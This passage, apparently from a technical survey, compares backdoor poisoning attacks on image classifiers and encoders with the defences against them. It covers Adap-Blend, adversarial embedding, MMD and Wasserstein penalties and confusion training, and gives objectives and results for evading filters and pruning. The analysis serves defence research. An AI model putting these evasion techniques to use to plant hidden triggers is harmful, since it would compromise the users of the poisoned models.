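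*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) also found that Adap-Blend loses its advantage at high poison rates, using a different kind of measure. It scores attacks by how much clean and triggered images differ in the information shared between input and representation, and between representation and prediction. Lower scores mean a stealthier attack. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Adap-Blend scored 0.474 and plain Blend 0.444. BadNets generally had one of the best scores, so this measure doesn't track latent separability alone.

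More poison can even weaken the attack itself. When Tajalli and colleagues raised the poison rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.3% to 5%, Adap-Patch's success rate fell from 92.2% to 30.1% and Adap-Blend's from 87.9% to 53.9%. Perhaps a network can memorise a few hundred conflicting labels one by one, but with thousands it has to learn how often each label appears with the trigger. In Adap-Patch, images with the trigger carry their true label more often than the attacker's target label.

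### Other data sets and networks

The results on GTSRB traffic signs are harder to interpret. SPECTRE removed none of the payload of plain Blend, Dynamic or TaCT there, so its failure to remove any of Adap-Blend's is not evidence of stealth. Activation clustering is more informative, since it removed 84.8% of Blend's payload and none of Adap-Blend's. For the patch attacks, all four filters caught at least 97% of BadNets. Against Adap-Patch, activation clustering and SPECTRE caught none, and SCAn caught 35.6%. Spectral signatures still removed 74.4% of Adap-Patch's payload, but it also deleted a quarter of the clean data. Adap-Patch's stealth came with a lower success rate on this data set, 63.1% compared with 99.5% for BadNets.

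On Imagenette, a ten-class set of larger photographs, the results were similar to those on CIFAR-10. SPECTRE removed the whole payload of plain Blend and of an ordinary patch attack, but none of the payload of Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch. Spectral signatures removed 14.9% of Adap-Patch's payload and 15.0% of the clean images, which is no better than chance. Activation clustering and SCAn missed all the attacks, including the ordinary ones. Without a filter, the attack success rate was 60.8% for Adap-Blend and 85.7% for Adap-Patch.

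Qi and colleagues also trained two other networks on CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and MobileNet-V2. Activation clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE removed none of the payload with either network. Spectral signatures removed about 3% of the payload with MobileNet-V2. With VGG-16, it removed 59.3% of Adap-Blend's payload and 53.3% of Adap-Patch's, about as much as it had removed from plain Blend with ResNet-20. These tests show that the four filters don't reliably stop the new attacks on other networks. They included no ordinary attacks for comparison, so they can't show how much of the failure is due to the new design.

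### Defences that don't look for separate groups

In Qi and colleagues' tests, some defences that don't rely on latent separability still worked. Neural Cleanse reduced Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, about as low as BadNets' 1.7%. Unlike a TaCT trigger, the patches work on images from any class, so the defence can search for them and train the network to ignore them. Neural Cleanse didn't work on either blended attack. Adap-Blend still succeeded 72.4% of the time, and Blend 87.5%.

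Fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, lowered clean accuracy to about 80% and left attack success rates at 77.5% for Adap-Blend and 99.5% for Adap-Patch. Neural attention distillation, which fine-tunes a copy of the network on clean images and uses it to retrain the original, cut those rates to 9.5% and 19.5% but also lowered clean accuracy to about 81%. Anti-backdoor learning sets aside the 1% of training images that the network fits most easily, on the theory that these are poisoned. None of the images it set aside were poisoned in either new attack. It did little better on the older attacks, where at most 4.2% of the images it set aside were poisoned.

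The attacks had mixed results against defences that repair a trained network. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025), Adap-Blend withstood four pruning defences better than plain Blend did, with average attack success rates of 66.1% and 39.7% respectively. It did worse than Blend against five fine-tuning defences, averaging 33.3% to Blend's 62.0%. One of the five, feature shift tuning, cut Adap-Blend to 1.2% but left Blend at 100%. The paper that introduced this defence, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), likewise reports that it removes both Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch across various numbers of regularization samples.

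Using a stronger trigger at test time makes Adap-Patch easier to detect with STRIP, the image-overlay test that failed against TaCT. When Qi and colleagues set STRIP to reject about 10% of clean images, it caught only 21.3% of Adap-Patch's payload samples in the training set, compared with all of those from BadNets, but it caught 99.9% of the triggered test images. An attacker can make detection less likely by weakening the test trigger, but the attack then succeeds less often. With one weaker version, STRIP caught 35.0% of triggered inputs and the attack succeeded only 59.7% of the time.

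Tajalli and colleagues found a similar difference between training and test images in the representations themselves. Their silhouette scores, which describe the poisoned training images, confirmed the low separation. On CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch scored 0.05 and Adap-Blend 0.15, compared with 0.28 for Blend at the same poison rate. In 15 training runs with three target classes, Adap-Patch never scored above 0.20. The adaptive attacks mostly lost this advantage on a second measure, which compares clean images with triggered test images. Adap-Blend scored 2.10, plain Blend 2.08 and Adap-Patch 1.91, where higher means further apart. The full trigger evidently still moves an image a long way, but this doesn't help a training-set filter, which has no images with the full trigger to examine.

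### The difference that remained

Qi and colleagues used a support vector machine to fit the boundary mentioned in the previous section, using the true poison labels, and plotted each point's distance from it. The poisoned and clean groups still differed, which suggests that the filters failed because they looked for the difference in the wrong place, not because the groups were identical.

The boundary is fitted to the same points it is then used to separate, so some difference would appear even between groups drawn from the same distribution. If 150 and 5,000 points are drawn at random from the same normal distribution in 64 dimensions, the two groups' means will lie about 0.66 standard deviations apart along the direction that best separates them. Qi and colleagues published histograms but didn't report the size of the gap, and they don't mention testing the boundary on new points. The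 histograms are therefore good evidence that the new attacks reduced the separation, but weaker evidence of how much remained.

A real but moderate difference could also escape a filter that lacks the labels. Suppose the filter has whitened the class perfectly, so clean images have variance 1 in every direction. With about 5,150 points in 64 dimensions, chance alone pushes the largest measured variance to about 1.24. By a standard result on large random matrices, a group of 150 has to lie about 2 standard deviations from the rest before the direction of largest variance starts to point towards it. With a payload of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.9. At the lower payload, this kind of filter would therefore miss a shift of 1.5 standard deviations that someone with the true labels could easily see. The calculation assumes normally distributed data, but it shows how the attacks could beat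 SPECTRE without making the two groups identical.

### Can poisoning alone remove the difference?

Attackers who control training had already made poisoned and clean samples nearly indistinguishable in latent space. Later work has used several approaches to study whether poisoning alone can do the same.

One approach, used in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023), is to poison images near the boundary between two classes instead of picking them at random. The network already classifies these images with low confidence, so the trigger doesn't have to move them as far, and they end up closer to the centre of the target class, though some distance may remain.

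Yang and colleagues showed that a defender can find the difference without the true poison labels. Their detector matches each training image's representation as closely as possible with a mix of the representations of 30 known clean images from the same class. It then checks whether the remainders for many images point in the same direction. It found 98.6% of Adap-Blend's payload on CIFAR-10, 99.8% on CIFAR-100 and 98.7% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

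Those results leave some doubt about whether the detector would catch the original attack. On CIFAR-10, the payload was 500 images, well above the range in which Adap-Blend is hardest to detect, and the detector flagged over three clean images for every poisoned one. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training images, the payload made up half of the target class. A payload of 3% of its class, as in Qi and colleagues' main experiment, would be a harder test.

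*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the structure of the data, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature. If a tenth of the bird photographs in a data set had a grey pixel in the corner, only knowledge about bird photographs would suggest that someone had put it there. The detector proposed in the paper assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but regularization samples are meant to weaken that feature. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no detector can work without some assumption about the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. Neither result implies that a poison-only attacker can defeat a defender who makes reasonable assumptions about ordinary photographs.

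Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, also describes a limit on attackers who use only the labels of poisoned data to install the rule that decides whether an input counts as triggered. The model has to learn the rule from those data, so an attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with access to the model can relearn any rule that can be installed this way, given as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used. In Kaneko's experiments on language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover. But the defender in this theorem starts with labelled triggers, much like the support vector machine in Qi and colleagues' test, and a filter has to work without them.

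*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that claims of stealth for existing poisoning attacks are based on informal measures or on tests against particular defences. None of these attacks has been proven undetectable by every efficient detector, according to the paper.

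## Attackers who control training

Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch narrow the gap between poisoned and clean representations by changing only the training data. Tan and Shokri's 2019 attack, adversarial embedding, instead adds that goal to the training objective. Later attacks of this kind differ mainly in how they measure the gap.

### Training against a discriminator

Adversarial embedding trains a classifier and a discriminator against each other. The classifier's early layers $H$ turn an image $x$ into a representation $H(x)$, and its remaining layers $C$ turn the representation into a prediction. The discriminator $D$, a small three-layer network, receives only the representation and estimates the probability that the image is poisoned.

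Let $B(x)$ be 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. The discriminator minimises its own classification loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big),$$

while the classifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(C(H(x)),y\big)-\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_D\big(D(H(x)),B(x)\big).$$

The first term trains the classifier to give each image its training label, which for poisoned images is the target class. The second term is the discriminator's loss with the sign reversed, so it trains the classifier to increase that loss. Tan and Shokri set the weight $\lambda$ between 10 and 50.

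If nine out of ten images in some region of representation space are poisoned, the discriminator's best output there is 0.9, which gives it a low loss. The classifier can raise that loss by moving poisoned images out of the region or clean ones into it. Such moves stop raising the loss only when the share of poisoned images is the same in every region, because the representation then contains no information about which images are poisoned.

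The same argument can be put as a formula. If $\pi$ is the overall share of poison, the lowest average loss that any discriminator can reach is

$$h(\pi)-I(Z;B).$$

Here $h(\pi)$ is the loss from always guessing $\pi$, and $I(Z;B)$ is the mutual information between the representation and the poison label, which measures how much information one gives about the other. The classifier can't change $h(\pi)$, so against a perfect discriminator it minimises its ordinary loss plus $\lambda I(Z;B)$. The mutual information is zero only if clean and poisoned representations have the same distribution.

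In practice, the latent representations of poisoned and clean images can't become fully identical. In Tan and Shokri's objective, the discriminator compares poisoned images with clean images of every class. An accurate classifier has to put all the poisoned images in the target class's region, so the discriminator can always classify images outside that region as clean. The attacker can at best make the representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean images in the target class, which is enough to defeat filters that examine one class at a time.

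The classifier only has to defeat the small discriminator network it trains against, so a different test might still find a difference between clean and poisoned representations.

### How the filters did

Tan and Shokri added a 4-by-4-pixel white square to 5% of the training images and gave those images the target label. They trained an ordinary backdoored network on these data, then applied adversarial embedding to it. They ran both filters on both versions of the network and retrained on the data each filter kept.

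The table shows how much poison remained after filtering with spectral signatures and how well activation clustering's two clusters matched the true division between clean and poisoned samples. The adjusted Rand index measures this match, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random split. The two success columns give the attack success rate of networks retrained after the filter had examined the adversarially embedded model.

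| Network and data | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, embedding | Success after spectral signatures | Rand index, ordinary training | Rand index, embedding | Success after clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 63.0% | 97.3% | 0.979 | 0.182 | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% | 68.5% | 89.9% | 0.997 | 0.271 | 91.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 46.9% | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.0006 | 96.2% |
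| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% | 54.4% | 90.3% | 0.997 | 0.642 | 74.3% |

Both filters worked almost perfectly with ordinary training, and the retrained networks classified at most 1.9% of triggered images as the target class. With adversarial embedding, both failed on all four combinations, even though Tan and Shokri helped activation clustering by always deleting the cluster with the higher share of poison.

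With VGG on GTSRB, the clusters still matched the true division between clean and poisoned images fairly well, but the attack succeeded 74.3% of the time after filtering. The data set contained 1,844 poisoned images, so a filter could remove nine tenths of them and still leave about 180, which can be enough to install a backdoor.

The results for spectral signatures should be compared with random deletion, because the filter removes so much data here. Poison made up 31% of the target class on CIFAR-10, and the filter removed 1.5 times that amount, about 47% of the class. Removing as many images at random would have left about 53% of the poison. The filter left 63.0% with DenseNet, which is worse than random, and 46.9% with VGG, which is slightly better.

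The GTSRB results are stranger. Poison made up 46% of the target class, so the filter deleted 69% of the class. Random deletion would have left only 31% of the poison, but with DenseNet 68.5% remained. The filter must have deleted about 2,770 images, of which only 581 were poisoned and the other 2,190 or so were roughly all the genuine images in the class.

The two groups were therefore still quite different in that network, but adversarial embedding defeated the filter's scoring rule, apparently because the poisoned images lay closer to the middle of the class than the genuine ones. A defender would probably still have noticed something wrong, since a network retrained on almost no genuine examples of a traffic sign should misclassify that sign.

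Poisoned and clean images were mixed most thoroughly in the VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. The Rand index there was almost zero, and the filter deleted 53% of the poisoned images and about 44% of the clean ones. The images may have mixed better in this network because Tan and Shokri trained it against the discriminator for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 30 for the other three.

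### A version aimed at pruning

Tan and Shokri also tailored the attack to one defence, the pruning step of Neural Cleanse. This step records each neuron's average activation on clean images and on images with the trigger. It then removes neurons in order of the absolute difference between the two averages, until the backdoor stops working.

To get around this, the attacker first runs the pruning on an ordinary backdoored network and notes which neurons it removes. The attacker then trains a new network to minimise

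$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta'}(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{rep}\big(z_{\theta'}(x),z_{target}(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{rep}$ is the mean squared error between the new network's representation and a target representation. The target is the old network's representation, except that the backdoor neurons' activations are multiplied by a tiny number $k$, such as $10^{-5}$. If a neuron's two averages used to differ by 2, they now differ by 0.00002, and the neuron moves to the end of the pruning order. Later layers can compensate with larger weights, so the backdoor still works.

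With DenseNet on GTSRB, pruning removed an ordinary backdoor but lowered accuracy by about 8%. On the modified network, it removed useful neurons instead. Accuracy collapsed, and attack success rose because fewer other signals competed with the backdoor's. But pruning also failed against the ordinary backdoor on two of the four combinations of network and data, and Tan and Shokri left those two out of this comparison.

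Rescaling works because the pruning rule compares raw activations. If the rule divided each difference by the neuron's spread, $k$ would cancel out. SPECTRE's whitening would also cancel $k$, so rescaling alone wouldn't hide poison from that filter.

The general attack with the discriminator was less effective against pruning. With VGG on CIFAR-10, pruning could still remove the backdoor completely, but accuracy fell to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

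### Distances instead of a discriminator

The attacker has to train a discriminator alongside the classifier, and a weak discriminator leaves differences between clean and poisoned representations that a filter can find. Later attacks replace the discriminator with a formula for the distance between the two sets of representations.

Xia, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing Backdoor Attacks with Multi-Level MMD Regularization*, use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two points are. For sets $X$ and $Y$ of sizes $m$ and $n$,

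$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y)=\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

This is the sum of the average similarities within each set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. If the kernel is the ordinary dot product, it equals $\|\Delta\|^2$, the squared distance between the two means. Penalising this distance therefore shrinks the term that poison adds to the covariance of its class. Gaussian kernels also respond to differences in spread and shape. Xia and colleagues found that every kernel they tried made detection much harder, and that Gaussian kernels worked better than the dot product.

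Their attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{clean}+\mathcal{L}_{poison}+\lambda\,\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\mathrm{MMD}^2\big(Z_{it}^{D},Z_{it}^{U}\big),$$

where $I$ is a set of layers, and $Z_{it}^{D}$ and $Z_{it}^{U}$ are the representations at layer $i$ of clean and poisoned images in the target class $t$. This penalty compares poisoned images only with clean images of the target class, so it doesn't conflict with accurate classification in the way that Tan and Shokri's objective does.

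The sum over layers matters because ordinary backdoored networks separate poisoned images from clean images of the target class at several depths. Xia and colleagues measured this separation at three depths in networks trained with four kinds of trigger. In about 70% of cases, the poisoned images were further from the clean target class than the nearest other class was, by all three distance measures they used.

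When Xia and colleagues penalised only the last hidden layer, clean and poisoned samples remained separable in earlier layers. On CIFAR-10, activation clustering applied to an earlier layer still had an F1 score of 0.96, and spectral signatures had 0.99. Tan and Shokri's attack also penalises a single layer, so it may have the same weakness, but Xia and colleagues tested only their own single-layer penalty.

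Penalising all three layers barely reduced average clean accuracy, from 90.7% to 90.2%, or attack success, from 99.3% to 99.2%. The detectors' F1 scores fell from 90–100% to 60–70%. Activation clustering, for instance, fell from at least 98% on CIFAR-10 to 55–65%. That made it useless, because half of the images in that test carried the trigger and a detector that flagged every image would have scored 67%.

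Neural Cleanse could still reconstruct patch triggers from these networks. Pruning became less effective, even when Xia and colleagues gave it the real trigger.

Doan, Lao and Li (2021), in *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification*, penalise the Wasserstein distance, which is the least effort needed to rearrange one set of points into the other. Their trigger is not a fixed pattern. A second network $T_\xi$ adds faint noise to each image, and the attacker trains it together with the classifier:

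$$\min_\theta\sum_i \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*}(x_i)),t\big),$$

$$\xi^*=\arg\min_\xi\sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),t\big)+R(F_c,F_b).$$

Here $F_c$ and $F_b$ are the representations of the clean and triggered images, and $R$ is the distance between them. The classifier learns to assign clean images to their true class and triggered images to the target class. The noise network learns to produce noise that makes the classifier assign images to the target class while keeping $R$ small.

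The Wasserstein distance is expensive to compute in many dimensions but easy in one, where it is enough to sort both sets and compare the values in order. The usual shortcut is to project the points onto thousands of random lines and average the results. Doan and colleagues use one line per class instead, given by the weights that the last layer uses to score that class:

$$R\approx\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}W\big(F_c^{\,w_c},F_b^{\,w_c}\big)^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

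where $K$ is the number of classes, $w_c$ is the direction for class $c$, and the superscript means projection onto that direction. This is fast and gives stable estimates, but it covers few directions. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and the representations had 512 dimensions. If two groups differed only at right angles to all ten directions, this estimate would be zero, while a filter that examines the whole space could still find the difference.

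The attack succeeded about 99% of the time on all four data sets, with the same clean accuracy as other attacks. Doan and colleagues compared its Rand indices with those of adversarial embedding on the same four combinations of network and data. Their attack had a lower index every time, between 0.0002 and 0.101. For VGG on GTSRB, its index was 0.101, compared with 0.642 for adversarial embedding.

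They also list higher success rates than adversarial embedding, but the two sets of rates may not be comparable, because Tan and Shokri's come from networks retrained after filtering. They plotted the spectral signature scores of 5,000 clean and 500 triggered images, and the two groups overlapped. The overlap shows that the filter would struggle on their model, but not how many poisoned images it would remove.

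*Imperceptible Backdoor Attack* (2022) describes a similar penalty, called entanglement regularization, and combines it with a trigger made of random values of +1, −1 and 0.

### Backdoored encoders

The same idea applies to encoders, networks that a company trains on unlabelled images and others reuse. A customer keeps the encoder's representations and trains a small classifier on them for a new task. If the encoder maps triggered images to the representation of, say, a truck, the customer's classifier will label them as trucks, even though the customer's own data are clean.

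Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, attack encoders in this way. One network produces a faint trigger for each image, and the attacker trains the encoder to minimise a weighted sum of three terms. The first pulls triggered images towards the target class's representation and keeps clean images where the original encoder put them. The second keeps triggered images looking natural. The third penalises differences in distribution:

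$$\lambda_{js}D_{JS}(P_{clean}\,\|\,P_{poison})+\lambda_{stat}\Big[\|\mu_{clean}-\mu_{poison}\|^2+\|\sigma_{clean}-\sigma_{poison}\|^2\Big].$$

$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which for two groups of equal size equals the mutual information that adversarial embedding reduces through its discriminator. The other part matches the means and variances directly.

DSBA succeeded between 93.1% and 99.7% of the time across nine pairs of training and downstream data sets. The best of the four other attacks compared stayed below 88%. Beatrix, a detector by Ma and colleagues, was about 97% accurate against an older attack on encoders but less than 50% accurate against DSBA. On one data set, it caught only 4 of 497 triggered images.

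It is unclear how much of this evasion comes from the distribution term, because the comparison without it covers only attack success, accuracy and image quality. Removing the term barely changed attack success (99.5% instead of 99.7%). Wang, Hasan and colleagues did not test spectral signatures or activation clustering. They note that the attack works only on customers who use an encoder from an untrusted source.

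### When the defender trains the detection model

Tan and Shokri ran both filters on the attacker's network. But both filters end with retraining, so a defender who can use them must also have the data and computing power to train a new detection model.

The ordinary-training columns in the table indicate what that defender would find. Those networks learned from the same poisoned images without the penalty, and both filters easily detected the poison. The trigger was a conspicuous white square in a large share of the target class, and only the altered training objective had hidden it.

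An attacker might try to achieve the penalty's effect through the data, by designing a trigger that produces clean-looking representations in whatever network the victim trains. In a first attempt, Xia and colleagues took a network trained on clean data and optimised a trigger to change its prediction while keeping the MMD small. They then poisoned a training set with this trigger and trained a new network on it in the usual way. The new network learned parameters that fitted the task more easily but hid the poison less well. The researchers give no figures for this attempt and say they still believe such an attack is possible.

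*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a new defence that adds a shallow branch alongside the main network, running from the image straight to the final classifier. Both branches train together on the poisoned data. A trigger is simple and looks much the same in every poisoned image, so the shallow branch learns it first. Extra loss terms then push the two branches towards different predictions, which discourages the main network from learning the trigger as well. After training, the defender removes the shallow branch.

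With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, this reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%. The size of the branch can matter a lot. In a smaller network, a branch of two blocks cut one attack's success rate to 1.3%, but with one or three blocks the rate stayed above 80%.

Zhu and colleagues then designed attacks against their own defence, assuming that the attacker knows the network's architecture but can't interfere with the victim's training. In one, the attacker uses a substitute network to adjust the trigger so that each poisoned image's features stay close to those of the same image without the trigger. This attack succeeded 80.8% of the time without the defence and 1.9% with it. According to the researchers, it mostly failed against the defence because stealth enforced by a special loss is hard to transfer to a model trained without that loss.

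The fall to 1.9% doesn't prove this explanation, because the defence was on and could have stopped the attack even if the stealth had transferred. The attack keeps a poisoned image close to its own clean version, whereas in adversarial embedding, Tan and Shokri's classifier moves the image towards the target class.

Another of their tests gives more direct evidence. The attacker optimised triggers so that the shallow branch would not learn them. This worked fairly well on the attacker's network, where the main branch sent 99.8% of triggered images to the target class and the shallow branch sent only 55.6%. But the effect did not carry over when the defender trained a new network on the same images, and the shallow branch again learned the poison first.

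Results from Doan and colleagues leave it unclear whether an attacker must control training to avoid latent separation. The penalty in their objective acts only on the noise network, not directly on the classifier's weights. After 50 epochs of joint training, they fixed the trigger and trained the classifier for another 450 epochs on classification alone. Its representations of clean and triggered images still overlapped. Either the trigger itself causes little separation, or the classifier stayed close to the weights it had when joint training stopped. If the trigger is responsible, a poison-only attacker could use it too. Training a new network on their triggered images would show which explanation is right, but they don't report such a test. Until someone runs one, a careful defender should start the detection model from random weights rather than the attacker's.

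### When only the model is available

Many users never see the training data. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* gives the example of a government agency that buys a trained model without any right to inspect its training set. Another example is a small company that adapts a downloaded model for its customers. Xia and colleagues mention car makers that use networks trained elsewhere. None of these users can train a detection model on the poisoned data, and for very large models this would be too expensive even if they had the data.

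If a customer sends clean images to a training company and the company adds the poison itself, the customer's copy of the data stays clean, so filtering it can't reveal the attack. The customer has to check the model or its inputs instead, but an attacker who controls training can prepare for either check.

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) checks the model itself for backdoors. It improves on detectors such as MMBD. For each class, MMBD searches for an input that gives that class the largest possible lead over all others. A backdoor tends to make an unusually large lead possible for the target class. But some clean classes have such distinctive features that their leads are just as large, so a weak backdoor doesn't stand out.

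CSO prevents the detector's search from using a class's normal features. In a linear classifier, for example, each class has a weight vector $w$ built up from its training examples. If the search may use only directions orthogonal to all the clean examples of a class, a clean class can't score above zero, because its weight vector has no component in those directions. The target class's weight vector is also built from poisoned examples, and their components outside the span of the clean examples still give a positive score.

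In a deep network, CSO uses about ten clean images per class to learn which features identify that class. It then searches for an input $z$ that minimises

$$-\Big[g_t(z)-\max_{k\neq t}g_k(z)\Big]+\lambda\,C_t(z),$$

where $g_k$ is the network's score for class $k$ and $C_t(z)$ measures how similar the features of $z$ are to the identifying features of class $t$. The detector flags a class whose lead remains unusually large despite this penalty.

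The CSO experiments used ten CIFAR-10 networks trained with Tan and Shokri's attack, with five runs of each detector per network. MMBD alone detected none of the backdoors. With CSO, it detected the backdoor and named the right target class in 40% of the 50 runs, and it raised a false alarm in 4% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks. Against DRUPE, an attack on encoders that spreads out the poisoned images and moves them into the clean distribution, adding CSO raised the detection rate from 4% to 60%.

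The improved detector still missed adversarial embedding in most runs. This is expected because CSO relies on the trigger's features differing from those of the target class, and adversarial embedding trains the network to make them alike. The detector may have succeeded in the remaining runs because the attacker's penalty covers only the representations of actual training images, while the detector can search through any input.

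The same detector, CSO, was much better at finding Adap-Blend, which hides its poison by manipulating only the training data. CSO detected Adap-Blend in 98% of runs, although the attack succeeded on 90.6% of triggered images.

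## Retraining the detection model to restore separation

A defender can defeat adversarial embedding by training a new detection model, but this isn't enough against Adap-Blend or Adap-Patch, which keep poisoned and clean examples close together even in networks the defender trains in the ordinary way. The defender can respond by changing how the detection model is trained. The model only has to treat poisoned and clean examples differently, and it can be inaccurate because nobody will use it to classify images.

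*Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) makes the general case for retraining the detection model and proposes a method called confusion training. Four of the six researchers also designed the two Adap attacks.

### The defender moves second

A poison-only attacker must choose the poisoned examples before the defender decides how to train. Filters such as SPECTRE make little use of the defender's advantage, because they examine the differences that remain after ordinary training, and an attacker can plan for that.

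Qi and colleagues express the alternative as an optimisation problem. Let $\tilde D$ be the suspect data, $\mathcal A$ ordinary training, $\mathcal A^*$ any training procedure the defender might choose, and $\xi$ the rule that flags examples. If the sacrifice rate has to stay below a fixed limit, the best elimination rates satisfy

$$\max_{\xi}\ \mathrm{TPR}\big(\mathcal A(\tilde D),\xi\big)\ \leq\ \max_{\xi,\,\mathcal A^*}\ \mathrm{TPR}\big(\mathcal A^*(\tilde D),\xi\big).$$

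This holds because ordinary training is one of the options on the right-hand side. But it doesn't help the defender find a better option, because a defender who doesn't know which examples are poisoned can't measure the elimination rate or search for the procedure that maximises it. The defender needs to know in advance some property that poisoned data must have. Confusion training relies on the fact that the attack only works if a network can learn the backdoor from the data.

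### How confusion training works

The defender first trains a network on the suspect data in the ordinary way, then continues training with two batches at each step. One batch contains suspect examples with the labels they came with. The other, the confusion batch, contains examples that the defender knows to be clean, each with a randomly chosen wrong label. For a suspect example $(\tilde x,\tilde y)$ and a clean example $x'$ with wrong label $y^*$, the loss is

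$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ell\big(f(\tilde x),\tilde y\big)+\frac{\lambda-1}{\lambda}\,\ell\big(f(x'),y^*\big),$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy. Qi and colleagues set $\lambda=20$, so the wrong labels get 95% of the weight. After 6,000 steps, an example is suspect if the network still predicts its label.

A small calculation shows why this catches poison. Suppose the network's prediction can depend only on the class of an image's content and whether the image has the trigger. For a clean plane, the suspect data give the label "plane" 5% of the weight, and the confusion batches split the other 95% among the nine other labels, about 10.6% each. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match these shares, so "plane" becomes the least likely label. The network therefore misclassifies clean planes, and the filter keeps them.

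Now take an image of a plane with the trigger and the label "bird". No image in the confusion batches has the trigger, so nothing contradicts the link between the trigger and "bird". The network still predicts "bird", and the filter flags the image.

This may also explain why the method works against the Adap attacks. In ordinary training, regularization samples limit the trigger's signal because the network can classify them by their content. That limit matters much less when the content no longer predicts the label. In the original Adap-Blend, 55% of triggered images have the target label and 5% have each of the other labels. In Adap-Patch, the figures are 40% and about 6.7%. If the network can use only the trigger, predicting the target class is most accurate in both cases.

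Three details make the method work in practice. It changes the wrong labels at every step, because a large network could memorise fixed ones while still fitting the suspect data. It picks them at random from all labels except the true one, which pushes accuracy on clean images below chance and so reduces the sacrifice rate. The clean images don't need to come with labels, because the ordinarily trained network can supply nearly correct ones.

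### Repeated distillation

Qi and colleagues run confusion training six times. After each of the first five rounds, they rank the whole suspect set by loss and train the next round on only the examples that the network fits best. An example dropped in one round can therefore return in a later one. On CIFAR-10, the training set shrinks from 50,000 images to 25,000, then 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500. If none of 150 payload samples drop out, their share rises from 0.3% to 30%. The trigger becomes easier to learn, and the network has fewer clean images to learn from.

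After the last round, the filter determines which classes to clean. It splits each class into images whose label the network still predicts and all the others, then uses a test similar to SCAn's to check whether two normal distributions fit the class's representations much better than one. If they do, it flags the class and removes the images whose label the network still predicts. It removes nothing from unflagged classes. Confusion training therefore still relies on latent separation, but it uses a network trained to produce that separation.

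The six rounds take only about twice as much computation as one ordinary training run because most of them use small data sets. On one graphics processor, confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 77 for spectral signatures.

### Results with 2,000 clean images

The table shows Qi and colleagues' results for the three attacks designed to reduce latent separability. The results are averages over three runs with ResNet-18 and a clean set of 2,000 images.

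| Data | Attack | Payload removed | Clean images removed | Success, no filter | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 100.0% | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100.0% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| GTSRB | TaCT | 98.5% | 2.4% | 99.8% | 1.9% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 94.2% | 2.6% | 53.4% | 0.2% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 98.3% | 1.6% | 93.9% | 0.3% |

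On CIFAR-10, confusion training left about six of the 150 payload samples in each Adap attack, too few to install the backdoor. It also removed at least 96.5% of the payload in eight other attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.2% in six others on GTSRB. In this benchmark, SPECTRE also caught most of the Adap payload on CIFAR-10 but none on GTSRB, so the GTSRB results are the stronger evidence for confusion training.

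The attacks may have differed slightly from the originals. On CIFAR-10, the paper lists 150 regularization samples for Adap-Patch and 300 for Adap-Blend, the reverse of the original numbers.

Confusion training also works on data other than small images. On ImageNet, with 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, it removed at least 99.5% of the payload in three ordinary attacks and only 0.1% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues suspect that it removed so few clean images because a network has more trouble memorising them in a larger data set. They then trained a much bigger vision transformer on the cleaned data, which reached about 80.7% accuracy and never classified a triggered image as the target class. On a data set of 600,000 programs, some of them malware, confusion training caught more than 99% of the payload in two attacks. None of these larger tests included TaCT or the Adap attacks.

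### With fewer clean images

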